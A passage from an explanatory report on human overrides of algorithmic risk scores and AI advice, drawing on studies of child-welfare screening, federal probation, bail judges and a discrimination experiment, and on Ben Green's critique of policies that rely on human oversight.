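The study treats a score as correct if the software would have produced it without the fault. It therefore shows that workers can compensate for bad data, but not that they predict harm better than working software does. As is usual in such studies, nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the families whom workers left alone.

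De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers succeeded because they could still open the underlying records, which showed the correct history, and because they had learned to assess reports before the software existed. Staff who have only worked with a score may do less well. The software did not display the inputs behind its score. Displaying them might have exposed the fault, or it might have discouraged workers from checking the records themselves.

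### Federal probation officers

US federal probation officers use a questionnaire called the Post Conviction Risk Assessment to decide how closely to supervise people. It has 15 items and sorts people into four risk levels. An officer can override the level with a supervisor's approval, and almost all overrides raise it.

*Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) followed 58,524 people for a year. The table compares people whom officers left at their original risk level with those whom officers moved to the highest level.

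| Original level | Rearrested, no override | Rearrested after a move to "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| High | 32.0% | Not applicable |

The people whom officers moved up behaved almost exactly as their original scores predicted, but closer supervision may have prevented crimes. Low-risk people whom officers moved to the top level averaged 3.1 officer contacts a month, compared with 1.1 for other low-risk people, and were probably more likely to receive treatment. Nobody knows what they would have done under lighter supervision, which is another form of the missing-outcome problem.

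A larger study, *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020), responds that the overall rearrest rate among people with overrides was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels. This does not answer the objection, because both figures count the same people and the same arrests. The table gives a better answer, because supervision could explain the pattern only if it had reduced a true rearrest rate of 32% to about 4% in one group, 11% in another and 21% in the third, matching the original scores each time. That is possible but unlikely.

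The 2020 study covers 259,571 people, 27,480 of whom had an override. It compares how well the original and adjusted risk levels predicted rearrest within two years, using the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is no better than chance. For people with an override, the AUC fell from 0.67 with the original levels to 0.56 with the adjusted ones.

Much of this fall came from a policy that let officers raise the level of people convicted of sex offences. Officers moved 93% of this group to the top level, and the AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Such overrides depend more on a person's category than on an officer's reading of the case. They may also reflect concern about how serious a new offence would be, which a count of rearrests does not measure. Discretionary overrides are a better test of individual judgement. With these, the AUC fell less, from 0.67 to 0.63, but it still fell even though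 officers had to justify each override in writing.

### Overrides and discrimination

Many people hope that a human reviewer will stop software from discriminating, as well as make decisions more accurate. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested the hope about discrimination in an experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the results. Each participant chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with either no AI, advice from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, or advice from a "fair" AI that did not. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

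Participants followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final choices but not nationality bias, because participants overrode some of its advice to suit their own preferences. In its summary of the research, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

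Participants in the experiment had a reason to follow the generic AI, because their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed in an earlier task, and the generic AI predicted this more accurately in the researchers' tests. Real employers may create a similar conflict between incentives and fairness. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override.

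Overrides in US courts have both widened and narrowed unfair differences, according to research described in *Ghosting the Machine* (2023). In Kentucky, judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which increased racial disparities. In Virginia, judges often departed from a risk tool that would have lengthened young people's sentences. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, about a third of judges produced smaller racial disparities than the software, and more accurate judges also tended to be fairer.

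### What separates good overrides from bad ones

| Study | Effect of human review | What reviewers added |
|---|---|---|
| Angelova and colleagues | Worse decisions from about 90% of judges, better from about 10% | Relevant facts from the better judges; irrelevant ones from the others |
| Hoffman and colleagues | Worse average hires by managers who overrode more | Impressions that did not lead to longer-lasting hires |
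| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Partial correction of faulty scores | The call itself and correct records |
| Cohen and colleagues (2020) | Weaker prediction of rearrest | Often factors that the score already included |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | No protection against discriminatory advice | Their own preferences |

Reviewers did best when they had relevant information that the software lacked. In Allegheny County, workers could check the score against the records. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had no extra information to check the AI's advice against, because the researchers had deliberately given them and the AI the same facts about each applicant. They could still have rejected the generic AI's advice on principle.

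However, more information is not enough to make overrides better. All the bail judges received similar reports, and most used the extra facts badly. Some mistakes are also easier to check than others. A worker can see that a family's record is missing from a score, but nobody can look up whether a defendant will come to court next month. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) lists data errors and unusual facts as reasons to let people override an algorithm. These reasons are narrower than a general belief that the risk is higher than the score suggests.

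Reviewers also get little chance to learn from overrides that make a decision harsher. A judge may hear about wrongly releasing someone but will never hear about wrongly detaining someone. This difference may help explain why probation officers' overrides nearly always go in the cautious direction.

### Do better reasons go with better overrides?

None of these studies graded individual rationales and then checked whether overrides with better rationales had better outcomes. The 2020 probation study, which comes closest, classified the reasons for 11,502 discretionary overrides and found that over half cited factors the questionnaire already measured. The most common was substance abuse, which officers cited in 25.1% of these overrides.

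An officer who raises a person's level because of a drug problem counts the problem twice, because the score already includes it. The officer may believe the score gives it too little weight, and some officers wrote at length about a person's addiction and failure to seek treatment. But accuracy fell overall, which suggests that such adjustments usually did not help. The study does not report rearrests by reason, so it cannot show whether overrides based on new information did better. The 2016 study had recommended research on how types of discretionary override relate to rearrest.

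The benefits office could test directly whether overrides with better rationales are more often right. An auditor would grade all 400 override rationales, and a colleague who had not seen the grades would decide from the files whether each override was right.

| Rationale | Overrides | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 240 | 204 | 85% |
| Incomplete | 160 | 116 | 72.5% |

This would be evidence that complete rationales accompany better overrides, but not that writing them improves decisions. Caseworkers may find a doubled wage easier to explain than a disputed household, and may also get wages right more often. The office should therefore compare overrides of the same type. It should also record whether each reason contains a fact the software did not use, because the probation study suggests this may matter more than length or detail.

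### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a US researcher who studies government algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when agencies follow them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies. Green concludes from the evidence that people mostly cannot recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, although the policies assume they can.

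On this view, that gap causes harm because oversight policies legitimise flawed tools without fixing them. If an agency proposes an inaccurate or biased tool, the promise that a person will review each result makes the tool seem acceptable. The review then fails to catch the errors, and the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

Green's experiments with the computer scientist Yiling Chen support the first part of the argument. According to *Man and machine* (2026), people who saw an algorithm's recommendations made more accurate predictions than people who did not, but were still much less accurate than the algorithm alone. The EDPS similarly warns that adding a person does not ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

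The field studies only partly fit Green's argument. The bail study supports the claim that most reviewers cannot improve on an algorithm, but its reviewers made a fairly good tool's results worse, whereas Green mainly worries about people failing to fix a bad tool. The Joint Research Centre's experiment is closer to that worry, because participants followed a discriminatory AI even after being warned about it. The Allegheny study is a counterexample, at least for scores that were too low.

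None of these studies tests whether agencies adopt tools they would otherwise have rejected. The claim is still plausible because a company can gain a great deal by pointing to a human reviewer, as Uber tried to do in Amsterdam.

### Better conditions or institutional oversight

One reply to Green is that reviewers fail because organisations give them poor conditions. De-Arteaga and colleagues, writing before Green's article, recommend designing systems that help people identify and correct mistakes. The benefits office could, for example, have new staff decide some claims without a recommendation, so that they learn to judge a file on their own.

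Angelova and colleagues propose teaching weaker judges to focus on the facts that better judges use, and limiting the discretion of the least skilled if that fails. This would be hard to do fairly because their estimates for most individual judges are too imprecise to identify who is skilled, even with tens of thousands of cases. They also did not test whether training works.

Green instead proposes moving the main responsibility from individual reviewers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's justification and evidence through a democratic process, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

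The benefits office could provide such evidence by running a trial with seeded errors. If caseworkers caught only 36% of them, the office could not present human review as a reliable safeguard. It would have to improve the software or the review, or persuade the public that the remaining errors were acceptable.

Institutional oversight would not remove the need for individual reviewers. The fault in Allegheny County arose when the software queried live databases, so a review of its design beforehand could easily have missed it. Hotline workers reduced the damage by consulting the records, but only the county could correct the queries.
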